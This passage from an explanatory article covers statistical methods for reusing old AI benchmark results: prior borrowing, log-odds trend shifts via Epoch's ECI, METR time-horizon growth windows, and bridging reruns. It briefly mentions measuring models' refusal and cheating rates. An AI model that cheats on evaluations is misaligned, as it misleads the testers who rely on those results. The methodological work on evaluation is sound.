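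Old data can also make false positives more likely. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* considers a trial in children that borrows results from adults, 30% of whom responded to the treatment. Borrowing raises the estimated chance that more than 20% of children respond, whatever the true response rate is. The trial is then more likely to detect a real effect, but also more likely to find one that isn't there. Similarly, a company that borrows an old model's good safety record when it tests a new model is more likely to wrongly conclude that the new model is safe.

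### Moving an old result along a trend

Discounting an old result reduces its weight but doesn't correct its bias. If models have improved since the test, the old result of 30% is probably too low for the current model, and giving it any weight pulls the estimate down towards it. A tester with good reason to expect improvement can adjust the old result upward before combining it with the new one.

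The adjustment to a score should be in log-odds, because adding percentage points could push a high score above 100%. A score of 30% has log-odds of ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7), or −0.85. Adding an adjustment of 0.75 gives −0.10, or a score of about 48%.

In the ECI's equation, the shift equals the benchmark's slope multiplied by the gain in ECI points. A shift of 0.75 requires a gain of about 9.4 ECI points for WeirdML and 3.6 for ARC-AGI, or about eight months and three months of frontier progress. If both models have ECI scores, the tester can use the measured difference instead of a trend over time. For example, GPT-5 scores 20 ECI points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 30% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the equation predicts 76% for GPT-5.

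The shift is also an estimate, so we have to include its uncertainty. The 30 successes in 100 tasks have a standard error of 0.22 in log-odds. If we assume a standard error of 0.4 for the shift, the combined standard error is √(0.22² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.46. The 95% range around 48% is then 27% to 69%, compared with 37% to 58% if we treated the shift as exact.

Widening the range this way already reduces the old result's influence about as much as a power-prior weight of 0.23 (0.22² ÷ 0.46²) would. Another discount for the same uncertainty would count that uncertainty twice. At a weight of 0.23, combining the shifted old result with the 12 successes in 15 new tasks gives an estimate of about 60%. Without the shift, the combined estimate would be 50%.

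### When to assume no trend

Refusal and cheating rates don't consistently rise or fall from older models to newer ones, so the tester should keep the old rate as the estimate and widen the uncertainty in both directions.

A general trend may also not apply to a specific skill. Epoch AI warns that its separate scores for mathematics and software engineering can't be used to measure how fast each field has progressed over the long term. The method scales all such scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the two could rise similarly even if one skill had improved faster than the other.

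Even for capabilities, frontier progress is a poor guide to how a smaller, cheaper successor will perform. The equation can also predict a higher score than a benchmark's faulty questions allow.

### How much history to include

Projecting beyond the models already tested requires a growth rate, which depends on how far back the data go. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated three rates. The last column of the table applies each rate to the 320-minute horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

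| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Projected horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 365 divided by the doubling time in days. Over three months, the longest and shortest windows give similar growth factors, 1.4 and 2. Over two years, they give 13 and about 300.

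The main argument for the long window is that it covers several changes in how developers build models, while a short window may reflect just one. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, argues that the update confirms faster growth since 2024. But it predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers can raise that share quickly only while it is small.

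Short windows also depend more on the newest models, whose time horizons are the least certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR expanded its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the long-run estimate stayed at 196 days.

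That stability is partly due to METR reusing the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the long series, because it didn't retest those models on the new tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. If the older models' horizons would also have fallen, long-run growth was faster than the 196-day doubling time suggests.

The case for the short window is that the speed-up is too large to come from a small measurement error. Between early 2024 and the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, an 89-day doubling time produces about 20 times as much growth as a 196-day one. A factor of two from the choice of tasks can't explain that difference, and neither can METR's March correction, which would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

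Ho and colleagues also found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. A forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. However, their method falsely detected acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none, so the break alone is weak evidence that progress sped up.

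The ECI and METR's time horizon agree, which makes the acceleration more believable. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost the same as METR's figure since 2023. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that both measures may be distorted in the same way. People design benchmarks with current models in mind, so both kinds of test could make progress since 2024 look faster than it was.

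METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol was too imprecise to show which of the three rates is correct. The rates predict horizons of about 11, 17 and 28 hours seven months after Opus 4.5. METR's main estimate of 11.3 hours matches the slowest rate, but its range of 5 to 40 hours includes all three predictions.

The short window seems better for adjusting a result by a few months, because it describes models built by current methods. For adjustments of a year or more, a tester should show the results from both the longest and shortest windows. If the decision depends on which result is right, the tester needs new measurements.

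### Bridging reruns

The simplest way to connect old results to new ones is to run the current model on a sample of the old test and the old model on the new test. Evaluators can then measure the difference between the models instead of assuming a trend.

METR did the second of these when it changed its tasks. On the new tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes, so Opus 4.5 led by a factor of 1.5. Comparing Opus 4.5's new result with GPT-5's 138 minutes on the old tasks would have inflated that lead to a factor of 2.3. METR also ran five models on the old tasks in both its old and new testing software, and found that the software explained relatively little of the change.

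A full bridge has four scores, as in this invented example:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 20% |
| Current model | 62% | 50% |

The current model leads by 1.34 in log-odds on the old test and by 1.39 on the new one. The two tests therefore give nearly the same gap between the models, which supports using them together.

If the current model had scored 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one, its leads would be 3.0 and 0.5. The gap could mean that the old questions had leaked, that the new test measures a different skill, or that the new test's slope is shallower. The tester should find out which before combining the results.

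A random sample of 50 old tasks is often enough to detect a large change. A score of 62% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so it would clearly differ from 30% but not from 55%. The sample shouldn't over-represent tasks the older model failed. If the older model is still available, running it on the same 50 tasks shows whether its original score still holds under the current set-up.

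If the developer has retired the older model, a model released between the older and newer ones can provide the link, as long as it has a score on the old test and is still available for the new one. Each extra link adds error. If each of four links has an independent standard error of 3 ECI points, the whole chain has a standard error of 6 points (3 × √4).

A rerun also makes the choice of weight less important. Suppose the current model from our first example tries 50 of the old tasks and solves 38, bringing its total to 50 successes in 65 attempts. The estimate is then 76% if the old result gets no weight and 70% if it gets a weight of 0.1. The gap between the two estimates is 6 points, down from 17 without the rerun.
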